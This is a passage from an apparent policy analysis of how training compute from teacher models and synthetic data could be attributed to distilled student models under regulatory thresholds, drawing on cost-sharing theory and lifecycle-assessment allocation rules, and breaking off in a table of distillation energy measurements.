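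Some methods use less compute by estimating the effect without retraining. Influence functions calculate how a small change in the weight of one example would alter the trained model, and *GUDA* approximates removal by making the model unlearn a group. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that many practical methods add up the effects of individual examples, which is wrong when examples overlap. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on narrower questions than how much a teacher contributed to a model's general ability. *DATE-LM* (2025), for example, removes the ten most influential examples for each of a set of planted false facts, retrains the model and checks whether it still repeats those facts.

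### Fraction of the teacher's advantage recovered

The last measure compares the student with its teacher and with a control, a model of the same size trained without the teacher:

s = (student's score − control's score) / (teacher's score − control's score)

If the student in the worked example recovers half of the teacher's advantage, s is 50% and the total is about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is seven times the total under the token share and well above the European threshold. The developer needs test scores for all three models and, unless a suitable model already exists, a control run that takes another 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

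This comes closer to measuring what the student learned, but the result depends heavily on the test. With Qwen 3 14B as the control for Mistral's 14-billion-parameter student, s is 51% on TriviaQA, 170% on MMLU-Redux and −90% on MATH. The last two values are meaningless because the teacher scored below the control on both tests. Qwen is a poor control because it had at least twelve times as much training compute as the student. But a weaker control would not fix the result on MATH, because the student beat its own teacher there and s would be above 100%.

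Even with a proper control, s varies by task. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students of under 1 billion parameters to summarize and classify text. Two of the teachers had 8 billion parameters each, but only one was a reasoning model. On summaries, the reasoning teacher's student scored 18.7 points above the same model without distillation. The other teacher's student gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. On classification, both students scored below 58. A third teacher's student scored 66.3, although it had done worse than the reasoning teacher's student on summaries.

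A regulator could average over many tests and limit s to between 0 and 100%. It would then have to choose and weight the tests, and those choices could determine whether a student crosses the threshold. Developers would have reason to argue for tests on which their students had learned little.

### Does more teacher compute produce better data?

Erben and colleagues raise two objections to proportional attribution. One is that, even with complete records, it is hard to link a teacher's compute to the quality of its data. This is also one of their reasons for leaving the teacher's compute out.

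For soft labels this now looks too strong. Busbridge and colleagues can predict a student's error to within about 1% from its size, the number of tokens it trained on and the teacher's error. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on the teacher's error. So the effect of the teacher's compute on the student's performance can be measured, at least for models of up to 12.6 billion parameters trained on English web text.

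A proportional rule doesn't follow, though. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher produces a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. If the share s stays the same, a stronger teacher always raises the student's compute total, even when it makes the student weaker.

For generated text, the evidence is mixed:

- In *BeyondWeb* (2025), students scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% when models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters rephrased their web text. Most of the improvement came from the first increase in size.
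- *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that data from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat data from a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse.
- In *ChartVerse* (2026), which trains models to reason about charts, 100,000 examples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than 600,000 examples from a 30-billion one.

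The task probably explains much of the difference. *BeyondWeb* argues that a model has to supply the knowledge when it writes from scratch, but not when it rephrases a page. Writing a chart problem with a worked solution also depends more on the teacher's ability than paraphrasing does. Even for difficult material, though, a larger teacher isn't reliably better. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) cites a finding that QwQ-32B wrote better mathematics and code data than DeepSeek-R1, a larger and stronger model.

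How much a teacher's data helps also depends on the student. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), synthetic text from one Llama model reduced error more for students with 1.5 billion parameters than for students with 300 million, so no single figure for the quality of a teacher's data would be right for both.

### From a capability gain to a share of compute

The other objection from Erben and colleagues is harder to answer. They see no reliable way to translate a gain in a student's score into a proportion of the teacher's compute, even if a regulator could prove how much the teacher's data raised that score.

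In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, rephrasing by the 27-billion-parameter model gave an s of 20% against FineWeb-HQ, and rephrasing by the 1-billion-parameter model gave 23%. If both models had trained on the same number of tokens, the larger would have taken 27 times as much compute to train. The rule would therefore add more than 20 times as much compute to the student with the lower score. The two values of s are close, so nearly all of this difference comes from multiplying them by the teacher's training compute.

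Diminishing returns cause a further problem. In the scaling law behind Pistillo and Villalobos's fine-tuning cutoff, error falls with compute to the power −0.15. The teacher in the worked example used 250 times as much training compute as the student, so the law would put its error at about 44% of the error of a same-size control. Closing half of that gap by ordinary training would take about nine times the control's compute, which is only 3.6% of the teacher's. Half of the advantage therefore doesn't correspond to half of the compute. (The law describes error in predicting text, not benchmark scores, so the 3.6% is only an illustration. Converting performance into compute directly would be a different attribution rule.)

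Some of the gain may also come from compute already in the student's count. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely each sentence in distilled reasoning models' answers was under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. The models included two students of DeepSeek-R1. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if it was much more likely under the teacher than under the original student. They called a sentence "boosted" if it was about equally likely under the teacher and the original student but its probability under the distilled student differed, because distillation had usually strengthened something the student could already do. Together these two kinds made up more than 70% of sentences on average.

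For boosted sentences, the teacher helped bring out an ability that came from the student's own pretraining. The method needs only forward passes through three models, so it takes far less compute than retraining. But the proportions change with the benchmark, the position in the answer and the cut-offs the researchers choose. A share of sentences is also no easier to convert into FLOP than a share of benchmark points.

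A legislature could fix s in the statute instead of measuring it. At 10%, the student in the worked example would have a total of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and any developer who knew the teacher's training compute could calculate that total. The fixed share would be arbitrary, as thresholds partly are. It would also bring back the problem of the student trained on only 1,000 of the teacher's examples. That student's total would rise by 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to put it above the European threshold.

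## Dividing one teacher or dataset among many students

The developer in the worked example trained the teacher once and used it for 20 students. Economists call an expense of this kind a joint cost: somebody incurs it once for several products, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it among them. Amortization divides it anyway. If k students share the teacher and its data equally, each student's total is

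amortized count ≈ 6nd + (2NG + 6ND) / k

Training the teacher and generating the data took 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing this equally among the 20 students gives each one 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding 4.8 × 10^23 for the student's own training brings its total to 6.7 × 10^24. The 20 totals add up to 1.34 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what the developer used. Full inheritance gave a sum almost 19 times as large.

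The total depends heavily on k:

| Students | Share of teacher and data | Each student's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 × 10^26 | 1.24 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 13 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.002 × 10^25 |
| 14 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| 20 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 6.0 × 10^23 |

Adding a second student brings both below the American thresholds, and adding a fourteenth brings all of them below the European threshold for systemic risk. In general, the students fall below a threshold T once the number of students, k, exceeds the shared compute divided by (T − 6nd), where 6nd is the compute used to train each student. Dividing the shared compute doesn't make any student less capable, and a developer could train extra students just to lower the compute attributed to each one.

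Amortization can also be combined with the generation-only rule. Dividing the 4 × 10^24 FLOP of generation by 20 and leaving out the teacher's training gives each student a total of 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 4.48 × 10^24 FLOP when the generation is counted in full for every student.

### Four ways to divide

An equal split is the simplest method, but a developer could also divide the compute by tokens used, assign all of it to the first student, or write it down over time. The methods differ in what the developer has to know and in what happens to earlier totals when another student appears:

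| Method | What the developer has to know | Effect of another student |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | How many students there will ever be | All earlier totals fall |
| Split by tokens used | How much of the data each student will use | All earlier totals fall |
| First user pays | Whether there was an earlier student | None |
| Write-down over time | The teacher's service life and the number of students in each period | Totals from the current period fall |

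An equal split is hard to apply because nobody knows k, the final number of students, when the first one is finished. If the developer forecasts 20 students and trains only 10, half of the shared compute is never counted in any student's total. If each student instead keeps the figure that was correct on its release date, the first is assigned all 1.24 × 10^26, the second is assigned half of that, the third a third, and so on. The shares of 20 students then add up to 4.5 × 10^26, or 3.6 times the real amount. Only the first 13 students exceed the European threshold, even though all 20 are identical.

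Restating every student's total whenever a new student appears keeps the sum right, but developers need a total earlier to comply with the law. Erben and colleagues recommend that a developer first notify the regulator when it has allocated the compute for a training run, typically three to four weeks before training begins. At that point, a divided count would depend on students that nobody has planned yet. Restatement would also change a model's legal status after release. The first student would start above the threshold and drop below it when the developer trained the fourteenth, perhaps two years later.

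Splitting by tokens gives each student a share in proportion to the number of tokens it used. If one student trains on all 400 billion tokens of the kept text and the other 19 train on 40 billion each, the first student's share is 400 of 1,160 billion, or 34%. Its total is 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and each of the others has 4.8 × 10^24. The regulator would have to decide whether a student that trains on the same text four times has used it once or four times, because counting more tokens for one student lowers the other students' shares. The method also requires training records from every developer that used the data, and companies rarely publish those.

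Assigning all the shared compute to the first student requires no forecasts or restatements. The first student's total is then 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP, about 260 times the 4.8 × 10^23 for each of the other 19, although all 20 learned the same things from the same text. A developer could get a low figure for its main product by training a small, unimportant model first.

A write-down treats the teacher like a machine that loses value each year. Suppose the regulator sets a service life of four years, so that the students trained each year share a quarter of the teacher's compute, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer trains 14 students in the first year, four in the second, two in the third and none in the fourth, each student's total is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the first year, 8.2 × 10^24 in the second and 1.6 × 10^25 in the third. The last quarter is never assigned. Only the two third-year students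 exceed the European threshold. If the schedule instead wrote off half of the remaining compute each year, those two students would have 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP each, and no student would exceed the threshold. The developer can finalize its figures at the end of each year, which limits restatement, but the choice of schedule can decide which models the law covers.

### The airport game

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, which is how to divide the cost of a shared runway among airlines whose planes need different lengths. A runway long enough for the largest plane serves all the others at no extra cost. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, surveys about a dozen ways to divide that cost.

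One of them applies the Shapley value, a general method for dividing joint costs or gains. If the users arrive one at a time, each is assigned whatever has to be added to serve it. That amount depends on the order of arrival, so the method averages it over all possible orders. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that when the cost of serving a group equals the cost of serving its most demanding member, the average reduces to a short formula, which matches a rule that others had already proposed for airport landing charges.

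The same calculation works for students that need teachers of different sizes. Suppose a teacher trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be good enough for student A, one trained with 6 × 10^25 would be good enough for student B, and student C needs the full 1.2 × 10^26. The developer trains the largest teacher and uses it for all three. In units of 10^25 FLOP, and counting only the teacher's training, the six possible orders give:

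| Order of arrival | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 1 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

The landing-charge rule gives the same result without listing the orders. All three students need the first 3 units, so each is assigned 1. Only B and C need the next 3, so each is assigned another 1.5. Only C needs the last 6, so it is assigned all of them. When all students need the same teacher, the split is equal.

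The result has several properties that most people would call fair:

- Students with the same needs pay the same amount. (First user pays fails this test.)
- No group pays more than it would for a teacher of its own. A and B together pay 3.5 units, and a teacher for the two of them would have taken 6.
- A student that needs a larger teacher never pays less than one that needs a smaller teacher.
- A student pays nothing toward teacher compute that it does not need. If C needed a teacher twice as large, A and B would still pay 1 and 2.5.
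- When another student joins, nobody already in the group pays more.

Only this method has both the first and fourth properties, a result Thomson credits to Moulin and Shenker. In *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees*, Dubey (1982) derived the same method from a different list of natural properties. An accountant therefore has good reasons to choose this method when dividing a teacher's compute among known students.

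All of these properties compare a user's charge with other users' charges or with the cost of going alone. The method's only input is each user's stand-alone cost, so it can't account for how well a student performs. The last property in the list also weakens a threshold, because adding one student can bring another's total below it. Suppose a fourth student, D, has the same needs as C. The charges become 0.75 units for A, 1.75 for B and 4.75 each for C and D. If A's own training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, adding D lowers A's total from about 1.05 × 10^25 to 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes A below the European threshold.

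Teachers also differ from runways in that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student through the capacity gap, whereas a longer runway does no harm to a small plane. A larger teacher takes more compute to generate each token, and the size a student needs is hard to determine. Niklaus and colleagues trained students of four sizes on web pages that models of five sizes had rewritten as mathematics problems. A 6.2-billion-parameter student gained about 2.5 points when the rewriting model grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters, and another 0.2 when it grew to 12 billion. It did slightly worse with a 27-billion model than with the 1-billion one. On this evidence, all four students needed only the 1-billion model and would be assigned no compute beyond that model's. Their scores with its text still ranged from 12.1 to 16.9, depending on their own size.

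### When a shared teacher saves compute

The number of students does matter to a developer deciding whether to train a teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, whose compute formula is the starting point for the attribution rules, studies this decision. Busbridge and colleagues trained their models on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, so that ordinary next-token training would not confound the results.

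They ran three sets of experiments. In one, six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters taught students of many sizes, with the student's training compute held at fixed levels. Another kept the students fixed, at four sizes up to 1.82 billion parameters, and varied the teacher's size and training data within fixed compute budgets. The last combined ten teachers with students of five sizes to cover a wider range. Together the results gave an equation of the form

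student's error = teacher's error + h · (A / n^α + B / d^β)^γ

As before, n is the student's parameter count and d is its number of training tokens. A, B and the Greek letters are constants fitted to the data, and the error measures how badly a model predicts text. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor h, which produces the capacity gap, depends on the teacher's error and the error the student would have had with ordinary training.

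The equation does not include k, the number of students. For a given teacher, a student of a given size trained on a given number of tokens should therefore have the same error whether the teacher has one student or a thousand.

The paper considers the number of students only when it compares compute requirements. In the scenario most favourable to distillation, a "fully amortized teacher", both switches in the compute formula are 0, so only the student's own training counts. Even then, distillation beats ordinary training only up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training does at least as well, because the model learns directly from the data instead of imitating an imperfect teacher. If the developer has to run an existing teacher, distillation can still be worthwhile, but the best choice of teacher changes because a stronger one may take too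 much compute to run.

When the developer must train the teacher first, distilling a single student is never worth the compute. Busbridge and colleagues point out that any other result would be strange, since training a teacher first would then be a better use of compute than training the student directly on the data. Distillation may be worth the compute when the same teacher is used for several students.

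Amortization is the right tool for this decision. If distillation cut each student's training compute tenfold, the upper end of Epoch AI's guess, ordinary training would need 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to match each student in the worked example. The amortized count for a family of 20 is 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP per student, so the developer would have used less compute by training 20 ordinary models. It would need at least 29 students to justify the teacher's compute, unless the teacher was also useful in other ways.

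### A dataset that anyone can download

A company can count the students it trains on a dataset, but it may not know how many others have trained. NVIDIA trained and released three models using its Llama-Nemotron dataset of about 30 million examples, and published the dataset on Hugging Face. An equal split on the day of publication could use k = 3, with one share for each NVIDIA model. After that, outsiders can train more students on the dataset without telling anyone.

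Cosmopedia, an older public dataset from Hugging Face, consists of 25 billion tokens of textbooks, stories and articles written by a Mixtral model. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, generating it took more than 10,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 hours at full speed would be 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At a more realistic 20% of peak speed, the top of Denain and Wu's range for inference-heavy work, the total would be 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

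One known user is a test model of 1.2 billion parameters that Niklaus and colleagues trained on 21 billion tokens, which took about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP. If this had been Cosmopedia's only student, its share of the generation compute would have been almost 50 times its own training. With 1,000 students the share would be 7.2 × 10^18, or 5% of its own training, and with a million it would vanish. The model's average score was 10.3 and would have been 10.3 in every case. (Good web text alone gave 11.8, so even the full generation compute would have been a poor sign of quality.)

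Nobody has to register a model trained on Cosmopedia, so nobody can find out k, the number of such models, and it can only grow. A dataset can also be used to make other datasets. Niklaus and colleagues had models rephrase Cosmopedia's text to make new training data, and a complete division would have to assign part of the compute used to generate Cosmopedia to every model trained on the rephrased text.

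Their own public dataset, FinePhrase, shows that the compute to be divided can also shrink. It has 486 billion tokens, 19 times as many as Cosmopedia, but the model that wrote it has only 1.7 billion parameters. Writing the text took about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, not counting the compute for reading the input pages. That is less than a quarter of the Cosmopedia estimate, and the researchers report that FinePhrase produces better students than any earlier synthetic dataset they tested.

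An equal split is hardly worthwhile for public data, because as the number of users grows, each student's total approaches what it would be if generating the data had taken no compute. The European Commission simply leaves publicly accessible synthetic data out of the count. Erben and colleagues leave out all reusable data, public or not, which in effect assumes an unlimited number of users. That assumption is reasonable for Cosmopedia, but less so for a private dataset that one company made for three models.

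### What has to add up

An account of compute needs to divide a shared teacher or dataset among its students to avoid double counting. The choice of method is partly a convention, as in lifecycle assessment and carbon accounting, where people have long split one factory's emissions among several products. Any method gives the right total if the shares add up to the whole and everyone uses the same method.

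Even here, dividing the teacher's training compute among its students is often a mistake, because the teacher may be a product with its own compute count. If the teacher in the worked example keeps its 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the students also divide that amount, it is counted twice. If the teacher instead counts as one of 21 equal users of its own training, its total drops to 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the most capable model in the family falls below the European threshold just because it has students. It is more sensible for the teacher to keep its training compute and for the students to divide only the generation compute. Each of the 20 students then has 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the total for the teacher and students is 1.34 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches the compute actually used.

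Dividing compute among students also hides large developers. The company behind the 20 students used 1.34 × 10^26 FLOP, but an equal split assigns no student more than 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher stays unreleased, a regulator looking for well-resourced companies would have to add up the compute assigned to each company's models before applying a threshold.

If a compute threshold serves as a proxy for capability, the amounts attributed to the students do not need to add up to the compute actually spent. A teacher's training can help 20 students without limiting each to a twentieth of the benefit, because text is not used up when a model trains on it. The scaling law gives the same prediction for a student in a family of two as for an identical student in a family of 20, but an equal split gives the first a total of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the second 6.7 × 10^24. This ninefold difference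 comes entirely from the number of other models in the family, which does not affect what either student can do.

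## Allocation rules borrowed from lifecycle assessment and carbon accounting

Lifecycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Practitioners routinely have to divide these effects among products made together, such as the diesel, petrol and bitumen that a refinery makes from the same crude oil. They call this division allocation and have written standards for it. A teacher model that answers customers' questions and also generates training data is a similar process with two products.

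### The order of preference

ISO 14044, the international standard for lifecycle assessment, sets out three steps for a process with several products:

1. Avoid allocation where possible, either by splitting the process into separate ones or by expanding the system to include what the other products do.
2. Otherwise, divide the burden by physical relationships, so that the shares reflect how inputs and emissions change when the process makes more or less of each product.
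3. If no physical relationship works, use another one, such as the products' economic value.

The GHG Protocol's *Product Life Cycle Accounting and Reporting Standard*, which covers the greenhouse gas emissions of products, keeps this order and adds another way to avoid allocation. The assessor can redefine what is being measured, so a bottle maker, for example, can report on a bottle filled with drink instead of the bottle alone. A by-product with no economic value counts as waste and takes no share of the emissions.

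Experts still disagree about how to apply ISO's order of allocation methods. ISO added an annex on allocation in 2020. In the British edition, BSI's *Environmental management* (2021), the UK committee warns that readers could think the annex contradicts the main text. 2.-0 LCA consultants' *Comparison of the GHG protocol with the ISO 14040 series* treats allocation by revenue as ISO's default for joint products, although the main text puts economic value last. PACT (2026), a methodology for product carbon footprints, includes a decision tree meant to make companies apply the ISO and GHG Protocol rules consistently.

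Subdivision separates the teacher's inference that generated training data from its inference that served customers. In the worked example, generating the data took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Subdivision cannot split the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher, because both uses rely on the same parameters. Redefining the unit would give one figure for the teacher and its students together, so a regulator would have no separate figure for the student.

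When a process makes two products, system expansion calculates one product's share by subtracting what it would have taken to supply the other product another way from the total. In an example from the GHG Protocol, a pulp mill emits 1,000 kg of greenhouse gases and also supplies electricity that would have caused 50 kg of emissions on the ordinary grid, so 950 kg is attributed to the pulp. To apply this method to a teacher model, an assessor would have to determine which other model could have served the teacher's customers. If only an equally large model could have, the whole training run is subtracted and none of it is attributed to the data. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have been enough, the remaining 3 × 10^25 FLOP is attributed to the data.

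Tokens and FLOP are the obvious physical keys, but they fail ISO's test for step 2 because training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP whether it later generates one trillion tokens or a hundred trillion. A physical key is arbitrary for that training compute. It would be accurate for generation compute, which rises with every token, but subdivision has already assigned that compute.

In cases like this, the GHG Protocol prefers to allocate by economic value. Its example is lobster fishing, where other fish can make up much of the catch by weight, but the crew would probably not have caught them in the same way without the lobsters. The choice of allocation key can change the result a good deal. At GNP Company, an American poultry producer, chicken breasts were 16% of the bird's mass but about 35% of the revenue. The company allocated by revenue, partly because most of the demand was for the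 breasts.

### A calculation for one teacher

Suppose the teacher in the worked example has these uses over its lifetime:

- It writes 198 trillion tokens for customers and reads 600 trillion tokens of their prompts.
- It writes 2 trillion tokens of training data for a single student, from prompts too short to matter.
- Customers pay $1.8 billion for its answers.
- The company never sells the data. It earns $700 million from the student and spends $500 million on training, running and marketing it, which leaves $200 million as the value of the data.
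- A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could have served the customers equally well.

The last step in valuing the data uses a method that the GHG Protocol allows. If a product has no price when it leaves the shared process, a company can take a later price and subtract the costs incurred between those two points.

| Method | Data's share of the teacher's training | Teacher's training added | Student's total |
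|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (tokens read and written) | 2 / 800 = 0.25% | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Tokens written | 2 / 200 = 1% | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Revenue | 200 / 2,000 = 10% | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| System expansion | 30 / 120 = 25% | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

Each total includes 4.48 × 10^24 FLOP for training the student and generating its data. The amount added for the teacher varies by a factor of 100, and the last two methods put the student above the European threshold for systemic risk.

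The revenue figure is also the easiest to change. If the company valued the data at the price customers pay for generated tokens, about $9 per million, the data would be worth $18 million and its share would fall from 10% to 1%. If the company gave the student away and earned nothing from it, the data could count as waste and be assigned no share.

When no allocation method is clearly the most suitable, the GHG Protocol recommends trying several and using the one that assigns the most emissions to the product under study. A regulator might like this rule for a compute threshold because it errs on the side of covering the student. But if one assessor applies it to the student and another applies it to the teacher, they could count some of the same compute twice. The first could assign 25% of the teacher's training run to the student's data while the second leaves 99.75% with the teacher, for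 a total of almost 125%.

### Recycled metal and reused data

When a material is recycled, its environmental burden has to be divided between successive users. The cut-off rule, which the GHG Protocol calls the recycled content method, assigns the burden of mining and smelting to the first product made from new aluminium. A later product made from the scrap carries only the burden of sorting, remelting and other work needed to make the metal usable again.

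For synthetic data, the rule assigns the generation compute to the first student trained on the data. It assigns each later student only the compute for its own training and for any filtering or reformatting of the text.

The analogy works well for text that has already served another purpose. Suppose a company trains a student on answers that its teacher wrote for customers. The company would have run the teacher for those customers anyway, so it makes sense to attribute to the student only the resources used to clean the text.

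When data is made to order for 20 students, the choice of first user can be arbitrary, because all 20 can train on copies of the same file on the same day. A piece of metal can be in only one product at a time, so it always has a first user. The cut-off rule encourages manufacturers to choose scrap, which can spare new mining. It also encourages AI developers to reuse data, which saves resources too, but the reused text makes the next student just as capable as it made the first.

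Carbon accountants have a second method, closed loop approximation, in which every user counts the material as if it were new. The product that supplies the scrap gets a credit for the new material the scrap replaces. The GHG Protocol recommends this method when buyers cannot tell recycled material from new. The same difficulty led the European Commission to exclude public synthetic text.

The credit produces absurd figures when applied to data. All 20 students would start with 4.48 × 10^24 FLOP, and the first would receive a credit of 19 × 4 × 10^24, or 7.6 × 10^25, for the generation that the others avoided. Its total would be about −7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the 20 totals would still add up to the correct 1.36 × 10^25. The method fails for a single student because the credit depends on the recycling rate, which cannot exceed 100% for a piece of metal but would be 1,900% for this dataset.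 Alcoa, the aluminium producer, assumed a rate of 95% for its truck wheels.

A third option, which the American Forest and Paper Association recommends for paper fibre, divides the burden by the number of subsequent uses. An assessor can estimate that number for fibre because it wears out. Wear doesn't limit how many students can use a dataset, so their number is as uncertain here as it is for an equal split.

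### Shares of what exists, and effects of a decision

Most of these methods divide an existing burden, which practitioners call attributional accounting. In principle, the results for every final product in the world would add up to the world's total emissions. Consequential accounting instead estimates what changes because of a decision. For joint production, according to the Danish EPA's *Geographical, technological and temporal delimitations in LCA*, this means estimating how a change in demand for one co-product would affect how much the process produces. The determining product is the one whose demand sets the volume. A dependent co-product, like the extra fish in the lobster nets, is produced along with it.

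If a company would have trained its teacher without any student, customer demand determines the training run. Deciding to train the student then adds only the compute for training the student and generating its data, which is 4.48 × 10^24 FLOP. The generation-only rule gives the same total, and its main justification is consequential in this sense.

Other circumstances lead to other rules. If the text already existed, the decision adds only the student's training compute, as in the student-only count. If the company built the teacher solely to make the student, the decision adds all 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of the teacher's training, as under full inheritance. If the company trained a larger teacher than its customers needed because it expected to make students from it, the decision adds the difference in training compute between that teacher and the smaller one that would have met customers' needs.

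Consequential accounting therefore fits better for a teacher that would have been trained anyway, if the purpose is to judge the decision to train the student. Ekvall's (2000) *Review of the Allocation Procedure in ISO 14041* holds that an assessment should inform people about the consequences of their actions. It considers system expansion adequate when an action affects functions outside the product under study, and subdivision and physical, causal relationships adequate otherwise. The Danish EPA's *Market information in life cycle assessment* draws a similar contrast with cost accounting, where different methods can suit different decision-makers. De Saxcé's (2015) *Avoiding "system expansion"?* goes further and calls allocation "an inherently normative procedure" that can mislead. The hundredfold range in the calculation above supports this view, although one of the four results came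 from a form of system expansion and depended just as much on an assumption.

The consequential approach would be hard to use in law because nobody can observe whether a company would have trained the teacher anyway, and the company has an interest in the answer. The company would have to show plans or customer contracts from before the training run, and a regulator could still doubt them.

The effects of a decision also extend well beyond the student's training. If customers switch from the teacher to the student, the company saves 2 × 10^12 − 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP for each token the student processes in the teacher's place. After about 2.3 trillion tokens, the savings exceed the 4.48 × 10^24 FLOP used to make the student, and the student's consequential total turns negative. That could be a good reason to train the student if the aim is to save energy, but it doesn't help decide whether the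 student needs a safety evaluation.

*Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044*, by 2.-0 LCA consultants, proposes amending the standard to require every study to state which of the two approaches it takes and justify the choice by the study's goal. Drafters of a compute rule could do the same.

### What published AI footprints count

Studies of AI's environmental impact have had to decide what to count in a model's footprint, and none of the footprints described here includes the training of a teacher. The early reference point is the assessment of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) describes that assessment as covering hardware manufacturing and the electricity the cluster used for training and while idle. That list does not include generated data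 or teachers.

Their own study estimates the emissions of the OLMo series, open models of up to 13 billion active parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, at 493 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Final training runs account for 312 tonnes, earlier experiments for 159 and hardware manufacturing for 22. This breakdown doesn't list generated data or teachers either.

A later study of the institute's Olmo 3 models does count data generation. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, break the total down as follows:

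| Part of the footprint | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 | 15% |
| Development, including failed runs | 2,757 | 65% |
| Data generation | 675 | 16% |
| Hardware manufacturing | 172 | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 | 100% |

Generating the data produced slightly more emissions than all the final training runs combined. It took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, an American supercomputer, some of which went to testing which prompts were too easy to be useful for reinforcement learning. The emissions figure is rough. It assumes an average of 200 watts per logical GPU, and applying the overhead and carbon intensity of the Texas data centre where the institute trained its models gives 675 tonnes, although Frontier is a different facility. The study lists no emissions for training the models that wrote the data.

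Both studies count the emissions from manufacturing GPUs but not those from making the teacher, even though a teacher is also an asset that a company makes once and uses for years. They spread a GPU's manufacturing emissions over an assumed life of four years, which comes to 0.013 kg per GPU-hour. Google has done more detailed work on its own chips. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called compute carbon intensity, which helps to estimate the footprint of training and inference.

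Mistral's assessment of Mistral Large 2 has a wide boundary, but it is unclear whether that boundary includes data generation. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives a total of 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent as of January 2025, after 18 months of use, including emissions from making servers. *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* attributes all of it to training, but The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* attributes it to training plus those 18 months of operation, which fits Mistral's wording better. *Life Cycle Assessment of an LLM from Mistral AI*, by Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out the work, describes the scope as complete, from hardware manufacturing to inference. Neither company's account mentions synthetic data or teachers, so it is also unclear whether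 Mistral generated any data for this model.

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which traces the impact of training from 2013 to 2025, has a narrower boundary that covers only the training of individual models. If a developer moves work from the student's training to the teacher's inference, a trend measured this way will not include that work.

Current standards do little to settle the boundary. Mistral followed the GHG Protocol's product standard, the ISO standards and a method for "frugal AI" from the French standards body AFNOR, but noted that no standard exists specifically for the environmental accounting of language models. According to Devera's *GHG Protocol Product Standard Explained* (2026), a commercial guide, a joint working group is drafting a single product standard to replace both the ISO and GHG Protocol versions. (The EU AI Act has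 its own documentation duties on energy use.)

The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* (2023) criticizes the GHG Protocol's standard for companies because it lets each company choose much of its own boundary, making every inventory effectively "bespoke". This may be acceptable when a company reports voluntarily to inform its own decisions, but not when a law compares the result with a fixed number.

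### Measuring the energy of distillation

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured the energy used in distillation, including the teacher's share. They used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as the teacher and OLMo 2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters as students. They fine-tuned each student in three ways: on the original answers in existing datasets, on stored soft labels from the teacher, and on new answers generated by the teacher. They did every run on a single H100 chip, logging its power draw twice a second and estimating the processor's energy use with software.

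The table gives the energy for the whole process, including evaluation, and in brackets the average fraction of the teacher's benchmark scores that the student reached:

| Student | Original answers | Soft labels | Teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.0 kWh (0.69) | 16.9 kWh (0.70) | 16.7 kWh (0.71) |
| 7 billion | 19.5 kWh (0.90) | 28.4 kWh (0.78) | 28.3 kWh (0.79) |
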